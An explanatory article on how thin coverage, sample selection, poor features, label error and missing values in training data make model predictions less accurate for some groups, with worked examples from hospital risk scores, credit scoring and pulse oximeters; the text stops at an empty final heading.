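# How gaps, skewed samples and measurement errors in training data make predictions unfair

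## What does it mean for training data to make predictions unfair?

Banks, courts, hospitals and employers use statistical models to predict, for example, whether an applicant will repay a loan, a defendant will appear for trial or a patient will fall ill. These models learn from records of earlier cases, called training data. If the records leave out some kinds of people, or describe them less accurately than others, the model's predictions for them can be wrong more often, or wrong mostly in one direction. Research on the problem grew quickly after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, made different kinds of mistakes about black and white defendants.

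Most of this research compares groups. A group is a set of people who share an attribute, such as sex, race, age or region, and for whom researchers can count the model's errors separately.

### How a model learns from records

A hospital might want to predict which surgical patients will develop a complication. Each past patient supplies one training example, which consists of features (recorded facts such as age, blood pressure and earlier diagnoses) and a label (the recorded outcome, either complication or none). A learning algorithm searches a family of possible rules for predicting the label from the features, and picks the rule whose predictions are closest to the labels on average across all the examples. This is called supervised learning because the algorithm works from examples with known labels.

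The algorithm usually produces a risk score between 0 and 1, and the hospital flags everyone whose score exceeds some threshold. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes the ideal score as a kind of lookup table that gives, for every combination of features, the share of people with that combination who have the outcome. Nobody can build the whole table from a finite set of records, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features and most combinations never appear in the data. The algorithm has to estimate the missing entries from people with similar features. How accurate the estimate is for a given patient depends on how many similar patients the hospital has recorded.

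A model can be trained without data on which group each person belongs to and still treat those groups differently. Many ordinary features correlate slightly with sex or race, and enough of them together can reveal either one.

Developers measure how good the rule is by testing it on records they kept out of training. Schenk and Kern (2024) explain in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* that a flexible model partly fits chance patterns in its training examples, so its error on those examples is systematically too low. Held-out records correct for that, but they usually come from the same collection as the training records, and then they have the same people missing and the same mistakes in the labels.

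### Counting errors by group

A model can have high overall accuracy while being much less accurate for one group. Suppose the hospital tests its model on 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, and the model is right for 90% of group A and 70% of group B. That makes 810 and 70 correct predictions, or 88% overall. If accuracy in group B fell to 50%, overall accuracy would fall only to 86%. Training also gives the smaller group little weight, because it minimises the average error over everybody. With these group sizes, raising accuracy in group A by one percentage point adds nine correct predictions, as many as raising it in group B by nine points.

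Accuracy also lumps together missing a patient who will have a complication and flagging one who will not, although these mistakes have very different consequences. The counts below separate them.

| | Group A (900 people) | Group B (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| With the complication, flagged | 243 | 22 |
| With the complication, not flagged | 27 | 18 |
| Without it, flagged | 63 | 12 |
| Without it, not flagged | 567 | 48 |
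| True positive rate | 243 of 270 = 90% | 22 of 40 = 55% |
| False positive rate | 63 of 630 = 10% | 12 of 60 = 20% |
| Share of the group flagged | 306 of 900 = 34% | 34 of 100 = 34% |

The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags. Several common definitions of fairness require one of the lines in this table to be the same for every group.

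Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group. The hospital's model meets this requirement by flagging 34% of each group, but it misses 45% of the complications in group B and 10% in group A. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed criteria based on errors instead. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, and so penalises a model that does well only on the majority. The hospital's model fails both criteria because its true positive rates differ.

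Calibration concerns the scores behind the flags. A score is calibrated for a group if, among members given a risk of 20%, 20% go on to have the outcome, and likewise for every other value. Without calibration in each group, a doctor who sees a risk of 20% would have to interpret it differently for patients from different groups.

In nearly all realistic cases, a score cannot satisfy all of these at once. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a score can meet three conditions together only if it predicts perfectly or if the outcome is equally common in both groups. The conditions are calibration in each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people who do not. The last two generalise equal error rates.

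*Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) shows why with one line of algebra. Let *p* be the share of a group with the outcome, *y* the average score of those people, and *x* the average score of everyone else in the group. A calibrated score must average *p* over the whole group, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*. In the hospital example, *p* is 0.3 in group A and 0.4 in group B. If people without complications average 0.2 in both groups, then people with complications must average 0.53 in group A and 0.70 in group B. Both averages can be the same in the two groups only when *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which is perfect prediction. The same conflict arose in the COMPAS dispute, where critics correctly reported unequal errors and defenders correctly reported that the scores were calibrated.

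Unequal error rates therefore do not by themselves prove that anything is wrong with the data, because even the best possible predictor will generally have them when outcome rates differ. If the model merely assigned group B a higher risk of complications, it would flag more of the group's patients, both those who have complications and those who don't. But in the table group B has a lower true positive rate and a higher false positive rate, so the model is worse at separating the group's patients who will have complications from those who won't. That needs another explanation, and the records are an obvious place to look for one.

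### Who is in the data, and what the data say about them

Survey statisticians began classifying errors in data in the 1940s. Their framework, total survey error, groups errors by where they arise. *The total survey error framework*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, illustrates it with a survey of what adults in France think about online privacy. The researcher must first infer each respondent's attitude from their answers, which is a problem of measurement. The researcher must then infer the attitudes of all French adults from those of the respondents, which is a problem of representation. Doing either step perfectly does not correct errors in the other.

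Schenk, Kern and Buskirk (2025), in *Fares on Fairness*, apply this division to training data, along with a more general version of it called Total Data Quality. The general version is needed because most training data come from administrative files, sensors and websites rather than questionnaires. The paper is conceptual and aims to help developers find the faults in how data were made that lead to unfair models, preferably before training. Wagner, in *What is data quality and how to enhance it in research*, gives examples from such sources. A person who labels an image wrongly makes a measurement error, and an administrative file that lacks whole records has a representation error.

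Four faults account for most of the problems in training data, and two of them concern representation. One of these is thin coverage, which means that the data hold too few examples of a group or span too little of its variety. Coverage can be thin even in a flawless random sample. A group that makes up 5% of the population will make up about 5% of the sample, and Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, point out that a model will probably be less robust for that group. Such a sample is adequate for estimating a national average, but the shortage matters when every group needs good predictions of its own.

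Sample selection is any process that makes some people or outcomes more likely to be recorded than others. Data from a smartphone app under-represent older and poorer people, who are less likely to own a smartphone. Records of a disease may include only patients whom a doctor thought ill enough to send for screening. One form of sample selection is selective labels, where outcomes are known only for people who received a certain earlier decision. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Having too little data about a group mostly makes predictions erratic, whereas selection can make them consistently too high or too low.

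Poor features are a measurement problem, because they can misrepresent people who are in the data. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, give the example of credit histories that count only bank loans. Immigrant communities have, at least historically, borrowed more through informal channels, so a careful borrower from such a community can have an almost empty file despite having repaid their loans.

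The remaining fault is label error, a difference between a person's recorded label and their true outcome. Nobody can observe crime directly, so risk scores for defendants usually use arrest as a proxy label, a stand-in for the outcome the court cares about. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the data will show that group as more criminal than it is.

The line between measurement and sampling problems is not always sharp. When a person's record exists but the outcome is blank, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, put the gap mostly under measurement, while Wagner puts missing data under representation. Mitchell and colleagues treat selective labels as a sampling problem, which seems more useful because the decision about who gets the loan determines whose outcome is recorded.

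Different faults in training data need different repairs. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces. The fault is one of representation, so the detector improves when she collects more photographs of women. A colleague tries the same remedy on a hiring model that seldom rates women as suitable, but adding many more records of women changes nothing. His model has a measurement fault. Its labels are ratings by human assessors, which are an unfair proxy for actual qualification, and the new records carry the same sort of ratings.

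Real data sets rarely contain only one fault. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) reports a check for three kinds of "measurement bias" in 14 data sets that fairness researchers use as standard benchmarks. Every data set had at least one kind, and 60% had all three.

### Two ambiguous words

"Bias" means systematic error in statistics and unfair treatment in everyday speech. If researchers ran the same survey 1,000 times, the statistical bias would be the difference between the average of the 1,000 estimates and the truth, while variance would measure how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. An estimate that is too high for everyone by the same amount is statistically biased but may not treat any particular group unfairly. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) argues that a real difference between populations, correctly measured, is not a systematic error,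 however unfair the difference may be.

"Noise" is just as ambiguous. Sometimes it means irreducible error, the error that remains for the best possible model using the given features. Gruber and colleagues use a die to show how this error depends on which features are given. The result of a throw is pure chance for a model with no information about the throw, but it would be predictable for a model given the die's starting position and every rotation. At other times "noise" means wrong labels, and some authors don't distinguish between the two meanings.

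Irreducible error limits how well a model can tell individuals apart, but the model can still learn the right probabilities. A predicted risk of 30% may be correct for a patient even though nobody can say whether this patient is among the 30 in 100 who will have the outcome. Wrong labels can distort the probabilities themselves, because the model learns how likely someone is to *record* the outcome, which may not be how likely it is to occur. Even purely random labeling errors don't cancel out. If clerks flip one label in ten regardless of what it is, a true risk of 20% appears in the data as 26%. Collecting more records of the same kind removes neither problem.

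### Accurate records of an unequal world

Even if a data set includes enough people from every group and every entry is correct, its predictions may still strike people as unjust because the world it describes is unjust. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias, and Mitchell and colleagues call it societal bias, as opposed to statistical bias. In 2018 women led 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have matched that fact, but whether it should match depends on what the search is for. In a harder case from Mitchell and colleagues, perfectly measured crime data would be free of statistical bias, but crime rates would still reflect social conditions and the way the law defines a crime.

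Diagnosing historical bias therefore requires a value judgement. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a dependence between a relevant variable and a sensitive characteristic that *in principle* should not exist, and treats its presence as depending on a prior assumption about how the world ought to be. Two people can agree on every number in a dataset and still disagree about whether it contains historical bias, whereas label error can be checked against a fact.

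*Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) distinguishes the fairness of a fitted model from data fairness, a property of the process that generates the data. If even an idealised model learned from that process violates a fairness criterion, retraining on more records from the same source will keep producing models that violate it. Changing what the model predicts, how people use the prediction, or the conditions that the data reflect can help. Sometimes people choose to remove accurate information. American credit reports, for example, drop bankruptcies after seven or ten years because lawmakers decided that they should stop counting.

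An accurately recorded inequality can be hard to tell from a measurement error, since both may produce the same data. For example, two lenders might each have files showing 30 defaults per 100 borrowers in group A and 40 per 100 in group B. The first lender's records are accurate, and group B defaulted more often because local employers paid its members less. At the second lender, 30 borrowers per 100 defaulted in each group, and clerks wrongly recorded another ten in group B as defaulting when they had repaid late but in full. A model trained on either file will estimate group B's average risk at 40%. For the first lender that estimate is correct, and refusing loans because of it extends the employers' unequal treatment of group B to credit, which better bookkeeping would not change. For the second lender the estimate is ten percentage points too high, and correcting the ten entries would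 remove the gap between the groups. The files alone can't distinguish the two cases, so someone would have to find out how the clerks record late payments.

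## Why can predictions stay worse for one group even with plenty of data?

A larger training set makes a model depend less on which people happened to be in the records. It adds no information about any one person, and it does little to help a model too simple to fit the pattern in the data. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) uses this distinction in a formula for the gap in error between two groups.

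### Splitting the gap into parts

If a hospital drew many training sets of the same size from the same population and fit a model to each, the models would differ slightly. For the same patient, some would predict a complication and others would not. The typical prediction is the one most of the models make. The best possible prediction is the outcome that is more common among all patients with the same features.

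Irreducible error is the error that remains even with this best possible prediction. Bias, in this formula, is error that comes from the difference between the typical prediction and the best possible one, usually because the model is too simple. A straight line cannot follow a curve however many data points there are, and a line that is close to the curve where most of group A lies may be far from it where most of group B lies. Variance is error that comes from individual models' predictions scattering around the typical prediction.

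Averaged over the members of a group, these parts add up:

error in a group = irreducible error + bias + variance

The gap between two groups is therefore the sum of the differences in each part. Here is an invented example, in percentage points.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible error | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Bias | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Variance | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Total error | 12 | 22 | 10 |

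Only variance shrinks reliably as the training set grows. Unlimited records of both groups would eliminate variance for both and cut the gap from 10 points to 4. Unlimited records of group B alone could cut the gap to 2 points, but only because group A would still have 2 points of variance. In either case, group B's error could not fall below 14% with this kind of model and these features.

The sum is exact for squared errors. For predictions that are either right or wrong, Chen and colleagues have to weight the terms. They subtract variance for patients whose typical prediction differs from the best possible one, because a model that disagrees with the majority does better in those cases. They also weight irreducible error according to how often the fitted models match the best possible prediction.

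According to their Proposition 1, when two groups have different irreducible error, no model can have the same expected error in both without additional information, unless it has more bias or variance than the best possible predictor. The proof is that a gap of zero requires the differences in bias and variance to cancel the difference in irreducible error exactly, and the best possible predictor has no bias or variance to cancel it with.

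In the example, the best possible predictor errs on 8% of group A and 10% of group B. With the same features, the only way to equalise those rates is to raise group A's to 10%. This is levelling down, closing a gap by making predictions worse for the better-served group without helping the other. But the proposition does not imply that every correction to an ordinary model requires levelling down. The model in the table errs on 22% of group B, and a better one could reduce that to 12%, group A's present rate, without changing anything for group A. Chen and colleagues therefore think that giving up accuracy for equality makes sense only when a model is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure anything more about the people concerned.

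Irreducible error is the hardest of the three parts to measure. Researchers can estimate variance by refitting a model on random resamples of its training data, but no estimate of irreducible error is guaranteed to approach the true value without further assumptions about the data. The analysis also assumes that the recorded labels are correct.

### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues tried their method on three prediction tasks and found a different pattern in each. In the first, they used 32,561 census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and left sex out of the features. The model missed 39% of the high-earning men and 45% of the high-earning women, and it wrongly classed 11% of the lower-earning men and 3% of the lower-earning women as high earners. Its overall error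 rate was 8.5 percentage points higher for men, plus or minus 6.9.

Raising the training examples from 1,000 to 10,000 cut the gap in missed high earners by 40%. The researchers extended the curve and estimated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 points in missed high earners and about 8 points in false positive rates. The false positive gap was already about 8 points, so on this estimate more data of the same kind would not narrow it.

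Part of the reason is that high incomes were much rarer among women. Outside managerial jobs, 26% of the men and 9% of the women earned more than $50,000. A model that had no other information and classed all of these people as low earners would be wrong about 26% of the men and 9% of the women. Irreducible error can therefore differ between groups just because the outcome is closer to evenly split in one of them.

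The size of that part is uncertain. One method estimated irreducible error at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Another estimated it at 0.1% to 4% for men and 0.1% to 2.7% for women.

The researchers also looked for subgroups with an unusually wide gap. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women but only 16% of the high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. The researchers suggest that the features explain managers' salaries better for men than for women, and that finer categories of managerial job might help.

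The second task was to predict deaths in hospital from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients in Boston. Error was lowest for Hispanic patients, even though they made up only 3.4% of the data and white patients made up 71%. It was highest for the group recorded as "Other". Death rates do not explain the pattern either, since Hispanic and black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but had very different errors. Among cancer patients, error ranged from 12% to 30% across the five ethnic groups. Some of that spread may be chance, because the data included only about 880 Hispanic and 570 Asian patients, and fewer still with cancer.

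The third task was to predict a book's rating from the text of a review. The mean squared error was 0.22 for books by men and 0.36 for books by women. Here the researchers' estimates suggested that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented sex could close the gap completely, so most of it seems to have come from variance.

### Credit scores and sparse files

Features can also contain less information about one group than about another. A borrower who has had one credit card for a year leaves much less evidence of reliability than someone with a mortgage, two car loans and fifteen years of payments, even if every entry in both files is correct. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) measured the size of this effect in American mortgage lending.

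They linked the 2009 to 2017 credit reports of 50 million anonymised consumers to property records, public information about lenders, and marketing data on the consumers' social and economic circumstances. They examined VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial credit score. They defined low-income applicants as the bottom quarter by estimated income, and used names and addresses to infer who belonged to an ethnic or racial minority.

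Mortgage repayment is a selective label, known only for approved applicants, so Blattner and Nelson looked at applicants' other debts instead. They counted someone as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years of applying. This measure was available for the roughly 91% of rejected applicants who had some other credit product.

The AUC, or area under the curve, measures predictive power as the probability that a randomly chosen person who defaults has a riskier score than a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants, or 7% lower. It was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income applicants, or 9% lower. These percentages understate the gaps because they include the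 0.5 that guessing would achieve. If only the AUC above 0.5 is counted, the score had 16% less predictive power for minority applicants and 22% less for low-income applicants.

The AUC depends only on how a score ranks people, so it would not change if the score overstated the risk of everyone in a group by the same amount. The gap in AUC therefore shows that the score is worse at ranking members of the disadvantaged groups by risk, which is a different fault from overstating risk for all of them.

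US law forbids the use of race in building credit scores, so a single formula has to serve everyone, and it may suit the majority but fit other groups badly. Blattner and Nelson tested this by building their own models on data from 364,979 mortgage applicants, 23% of whom belonged to a minority. They then trained separate models for each group and, in another test, gave the groups equal weight in training. The table shows the AUC of XGBoost, their most accurate method, which builds a long sequence of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

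| | Non-minority | Minority | Gap | Higher income | Low income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 | 0.891 | 0.814 | 0.077 |
| Separate models | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 | 0.888 | 0.814 | 0.074 |
| Equal weight for each group | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 | 0.888 | 0.812 | 0.076 |

Neither change made a meaningful difference. XGBoost was more accurate than a simple statistical model for every group, but the gaps remained. The researchers conclude that the relationship between a credit file and later default is much the same in all groups, so a formula built for one group works about as well for another.

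The researchers also tested for variance by training the non-minority model on only as many people as the minority model had. Its AUC fell from 0.887 to 0.884. If a shortage of examples caused the gap, the AUC should have fallen much more. In Chen and colleagues' terms, bias and variance both seem minor here, and most of the gap is a difference in irreducible error given what credit files contain.

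Minority applicants more often have credit files that are harder to score accurately. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with ten to fourteen, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores also ranked people less well if they had a serious past default, which was also about twice as common among minority applicants. Blattner and Nelson divided applicants into nine categories by length of file, past defaults and whether they had held a mortgage. Differences in how the groups were spread across these categories accounted for 46% of the AUC gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants.

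The rest of the gap appeared mainly among people with no recorded default. Disadvantaged borrowers might have relevant debts that ordinary credit files omit, so the researchers added data on payday loans (small, expensive and short-term), but the gap did not shrink. In a revision dated June 2021, Blattner and Nelson attribute the remainder to defaults that are inherently harder to foresee, for example because the incomes of poorer and minority households fall more in recessions. They reach this conclusion largely by ruling out other explanations. However, payday loans are only one kind of missing information, and other data, such as bank transaction records, might still help predict these defaults.

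The study, which *Reducing Racial Disparities in Consumer Credit* cites with a 2024 date, was still a working paper that year. Its use of inferred race is another reason for caution, because misclassifying people usually makes groups look more alike than they are. *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* reports larger racial gaps in credit scores than earlier work that inferred race from zip codes. Those gaps are in the level of the scores, not their accuracy, but misclassification could make both kinds of gap look smaller.

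#### What would equal precision change?

An imprecise score can lower approvals even if it isn't too low on average. A lender who knows that a score is unreliable will give it less weight and fall back on what is typical of the applicant's group. If the score were the lender's only evidence, the best estimate of an applicant's creditworthiness would be

*w* × score + (1 − *w*) × group average

where *w* is the variance of true creditworthiness within the group, divided by that variance plus the variance of the score's random error. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the standard deviation of this error is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. Their figures imply a *w* of 0.98 for non-minority applicants and 0.87 for minority applicants. Since the average minority applicant was also more likely to default, a minority applicant with an excellent record has more trouble standing out from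 a less favourable average.

The researchers modeled a lender who combines the credit score with other evidence, and simulated what would happen if scores were as precise for minority applicants as for everyone else. The approval rate for minority applicants rose from 37.4% to 45.4%, while the rate for non-minority applicants stayed at 54.5%, so the 17-point gap shrank by about half. The lender wrongly rejected 6.0% of minority applicants, down from 9.7%, and wrongly approved 5.1%, down from 14.1%.

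For low-income applicants, the same exercise raised approvals only from 35.7% to 36.5%. Wrongful approvals became rarer, but wrongful rejections rose from 6.2% to 8.6%. Better information about a group does not always lead to more loans for that group, because it also exposes risks the lender previously missed.

These simulations hold everyone's actual risk of default constant. They also assume perfectly competitive lenders who know how reliable the scores are for each group, and they leave out interest rates. The approval figures are best taken as an estimate of how much imprecision could matter, and they are less reliable for low-income applicants, for whom the statistical method behind the model had less information to use. The simulations also don't account for rejected applicants being unable to build up a repayment record, which can keep their credit files thin and could make the problem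 last longer.

### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

Credit files are less informative about some people because they contain fewer entries. Data can also be less informative about some people because an instrument measures them less accurately. Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger, estimate blood oxygen levels from the light that passes through the skin. Dark skin absorbs more of that light, and the device may then show too high a value. Doctors use the readings to decide who needs oxygen, and prediction models use them as features.

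Reports of the problem go back almost 40 years, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, but it drew wide attention only in 2020. That year, Sjoding and colleagues' *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* compared oximeter readings with laboratory tests of arterial blood taken at nearly the same time. At the University of Michigan's hospital, when the oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96%, the true value was dangerously low (below 88%) in 3.6% of measurements from white patients (99 of 2,778) and 11.7% of those from black patients (88 of 749). In a second dataset, from 178 hospitals, the shares were 6.2% and 17.0%.

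A later study, *Racial and Ethnic Discrepancy in Pulse Oximetry and Delayed Identification of Treatment Eligibility Among Patients With COVID-19* (Fawzy et al., 2022), found errors in the same direction among 1,216 patients. Relative to their readings for white patients, pulse oximeters overstated oxygen levels by an average of 1.2 percentage points in black patients and 1.7 in Asian patients. Errors of this size matter most near a treatment threshold, where one point can decide whether a patient qualifies.

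Suppose a model has to estimate the risk of dangerously low oxygen from the oximeter alone and is trained on correct laboratory results. In the Michigan data, 187 of the 3,527 reassuring readings across both groups were wrong, so the model would assign everyone in this range a risk of 5.3%. That is too high for white patients and less than half the true figure for black patients. Ten times as many records would only make the 5.3% more precise. If the model also had a measurement of skin colour, it could give each group roughly the right average risk, but it still could not tell which black patients with a reading of 94% were in danger. The hospital would need a better device or a blood test to identify them.

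Regulators have moved slowly. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices, recommended that makers test oximeters on people with a range of skin colours, but did not require it. Researchers led by the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health later searched the FDA's clearance summaries for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of these terms, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. A summary without them gives a hospital no evidence that the device works equally well for all its patients, although the maker may still have run the tests.

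In January 2025 the FDA published new draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). The agency asks makers to show that a device is accurate across the range of skin pigmentation and, as MedTech Dive notes, to state prominently on the label if it performs comparably for everyone. The FDA expects some devices already on sale to pass without significant changes and offers to review their new labels within 30 days. But the recommendations are again non-binding and exclude the general wellness and sports devices that the agency does not review, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*.

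The draft was still not final in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA made finishing it a second-tier priority for fiscal year 2027. Even strict rules for new devices would leave the old readings in hospital records, which developers will keep using to train models.

### Missing values

Many records lack some features, for example because a patient never had a certain blood test or an applicant left a question blank. Most learning algorithms need a value in every field, so developers either drop the incomplete records or fill in the missing values, which statisticians call imputation. The simplest method inserts the feature's average or most common value. More elaborate methods predict the missing value from the person's other features.

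Dropping incomplete records removes a larger share of the data from whichever group has more gaps. If a test result is missing for 5% of group A and 40% of group B, the hospital discards 5% of its examples of A and 40% of those of B. It still needs a way to make predictions for new patients who have not had the test.

Filling in missing test results with the most common value keeps everyone in the data, but it can make a model miss more cases in the group with more missing results. Suppose that in both groups 80% of patients would have a normal result and 20% an abnormal one. Complications develop in 10% of patients with a normal result and 70% of those with an abnormal one, and the model flags patients with an abnormal result. Among patients who had the test, it catches 14 of every 22 complications, or 64%. For patients without the test, the hospital enters "normal", so the model catches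 none. If tests are missing at random for 5% of group A and 40% of group B, the true positive rate is 60% in group A and 38% in group B. This gap appears even though the test is equally informative in both groups and the hospital applies the same rule to everyone, and data from more patients would not change either rate.

Predicting the missing values can work better if other features are closely related to them. But the errors in these predictions can also differ between groups, especially if most of the complete records come from one group. In *Impact of Imputation Strategies on Fairness in Machine Learning*, Caton, Malisetty and Haas (2022) compared several imputation methods across different learning algorithms. They found that the choice of method can significantly change both the accuracy and the fairness of the resulting model's predictions, and that the effect depends on the algorithm.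 A method that was harmless in one model may therefore be harmful in another, so developers have to compare errors by group after each change.

Another option is to treat "missing" as a value in its own right, which helps when the gap itself is informative. In Blattner and Nelson's credit models, one of the more important features recorded only whether the data lacked a figure for the months since a lender last wrote off one of the person's debts. Presumably most people have no such figure because no lender has ever written off a debt of theirs.

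But the same value can be missing for different reasons in different groups. Suppose doctors skip a blood test for patients in group A who look healthy, and 5% of these patients go on to have a complication. Patients in group B miss the test because their local clinic has no laboratory, and 22% of them go on to have a complication. If each group supplies half of the missing values and no other feature separates them, the model will predict a 13.5% risk for all these patients, which is far too high for those in group A and far too low for those in group B. Recording why the test was missing would let the model distinguish the two groups.

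## Does having few examples of a group make predictions worse for it?

Predictions for a small group can be worse simply because estimates from few people are unreliable. This error is the variance in Chen and colleagues' formula. If 20% of a group's patients develop a complication and a hospital has records of 25 of them, the recorded complication rate will typically be off by about 8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for 2,500 patients. Since a model needs such a rate for every combination of features, each estimate may be based on only a handful of people, even in a group of several hundred.

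A shared model can also make worse predictions for a small group because it fits the majority's pattern. Suppose complications occur in group A whenever a blood marker is above 50, and in group B whenever it is above 40. One patient in ten in each group has a value in between. A model with a single cutoff can use 50 and get 10% of group B wrong, or use 40 and get 10% of group A wrong. With 900 patients from group A and 100 from group B, a cutoff of 50 produces 10 errors and a cutoff of 40 produces 90, so training picks 50. With ten times as many records in the same proportions, the errors would be 100 and 900, and training would still pick 50. This error depends on group B's share of the data, not the number of its records.

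A model with a separate cutoff for each group avoids the problem, but it has to learn group B's cutoff from group B's patients alone, so the number of those patients matters again. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) saw signs of this in their experiments in *Representation Matters*. Errors for groups with few examples could rise more steeply when the features included group membership, probably because the model had so little data from which to learn what was particular to the group.

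### A scaling law for groups

Rolf and colleagues proposed a formula for how a group's error depends on coverage:

error in a group = σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the number from all groups. The first term is the error in learning what is particular to this group, such as group B's cutoff. It shrinks only when the group's own examples increase, and σ² sets its scale. The second term is the error in learning patterns that the groups share, so it shrinks with every added example, whichever group it comes from. The exponents p and q set how fast the terms shrink. With an exponent of 0.5, quadrupling the examples halves the term. The last term, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data, so it covers both irreducible error and what Chen and colleagues call bias.

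In the formula, τ is 0 if a developer trains a separate model for each group, because other groups' data then cannot help. If group membership makes no difference to the prediction, and the model reflects that, σ is 0 and only the total number of examples matters.

Suppose σ² = 2, τ² = 1, p = q = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000. A group with 100 examples has an error of 0.20 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.26. Its error is 0.12 with 1,000 examples and 0.09 with 5,000. Going from 100 to 1,000 examples reduces the error by 0.14, while going from 1,000 to 5,000 reduces it by less than 0.04.

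These diminishing returns affect the best mix of training data. The table applies the same numbers to group A, which makes up 10% of the population, and group B, which makes up the other 90%.

| Group A's share of 10,000 examples | Error in group A | Error in group B | Average error in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.260 | 0.080 | 0.0981 |
| 10% | 0.123 | 0.081 | 0.0853 |
| 19% | 0.106 | 0.082 | 0.0846 |
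| 50% | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.0883 |

Average error is lowest when group A supplies about 19% of the examples, nearly twice its share of the population. Even a developer who cared only about average error would therefore over-represent the minority. When group A supplies 10% of the examples, group B already has 9,000, so another example from group B improves its predictions by almost nothing, while another from group A still helps group A a good deal.

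Rolf and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Under their formula, the mix with the lowest average error gives each group a share of the data proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ is the group's share of the population. If σ is the same for every group, any group smaller than average should get at least its population share, and usually more. The best mix does not depend on the total number of examples or the terms the groups have in common.

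This result, however, requires the exponent p to be the same for every group, and it can reverse if the model has much less to learn separately about the minority. In the example above, the best mix would contain less than 10% from group A if group A's σ² were under a third of group B's. The formula also applies only once each group has some minimum number of examples.

#### Five data sets

The researchers tested these ideas on five data sets, each divided into two groups: photographs of animals and vehicles, skin lesions of patients above and below 55, reviews of history and fantasy books, online students with and without education beyond secondary school, and census records of women and men. For each data set, they kept the total number of training examples fixed and varied one group's share from 0 to 100%.

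For the photographs, average error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training data. For the skin lesions, it rose when older patients made up less than 20%. Between the extremes, average error hardly changed in any of the data sets, but the errors for separate groups often changed considerably. A developer can therefore often improve predictions for the group with more errors without losing much overall accuracy. After audits found that face recognition software was less accurate for certain groups, several companies had some success in improving it by collecting more images of those groups, and overall accuracy often rose too.

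The value of additional examples varied widely. For the photographs, the fitted exponents were about 0.5, so four times as many pictures of animals would roughly halve the error on animals. For the book reviews, the exponents were 0.07 for history and 0.02 for fantasy, so four times as many reviews would cut the group-specific term by only 10% and 3%, respectively.

But quite different values can fit the same data about equally well. The estimate of σ for fantasy reviews, for example, was 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.69. The exponents also often differed between two groups in the same data set, which violates the condition of the theorem about the best mix. The formula seems to describe well how returns diminish, but the fitted numbers are a weak basis for an exact recommendation.

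Rolf and colleagues also tested whether a pilot sample could be used to choose the mix of genres in a new dataset. They drew 2,500 reviews from each genre, fitted the formula, and calculated which mix would minimise error in the worse-served genre. On average, that mix gave lower error in that genre than equal shares or population shares, without increasing overall error. But across ten different pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% in a new set of 5,000 reviews, and from almost nothing to 82% in a set of 40,000. A small pilot can show which group needs more data, but it can't reliably show how much more, especially for a much larger dataset.

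One result contradicts the formula, in which more data from other groups can never increase a group's error. The skin images came from several medical studies. One of these supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 showed harmless lesions. Leaving that study out raised the AUC from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies. Extra data can therefore make predictions worse if the added images differ enough from the ones on which doctors will use the model.

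### Eleven mixes of the same data

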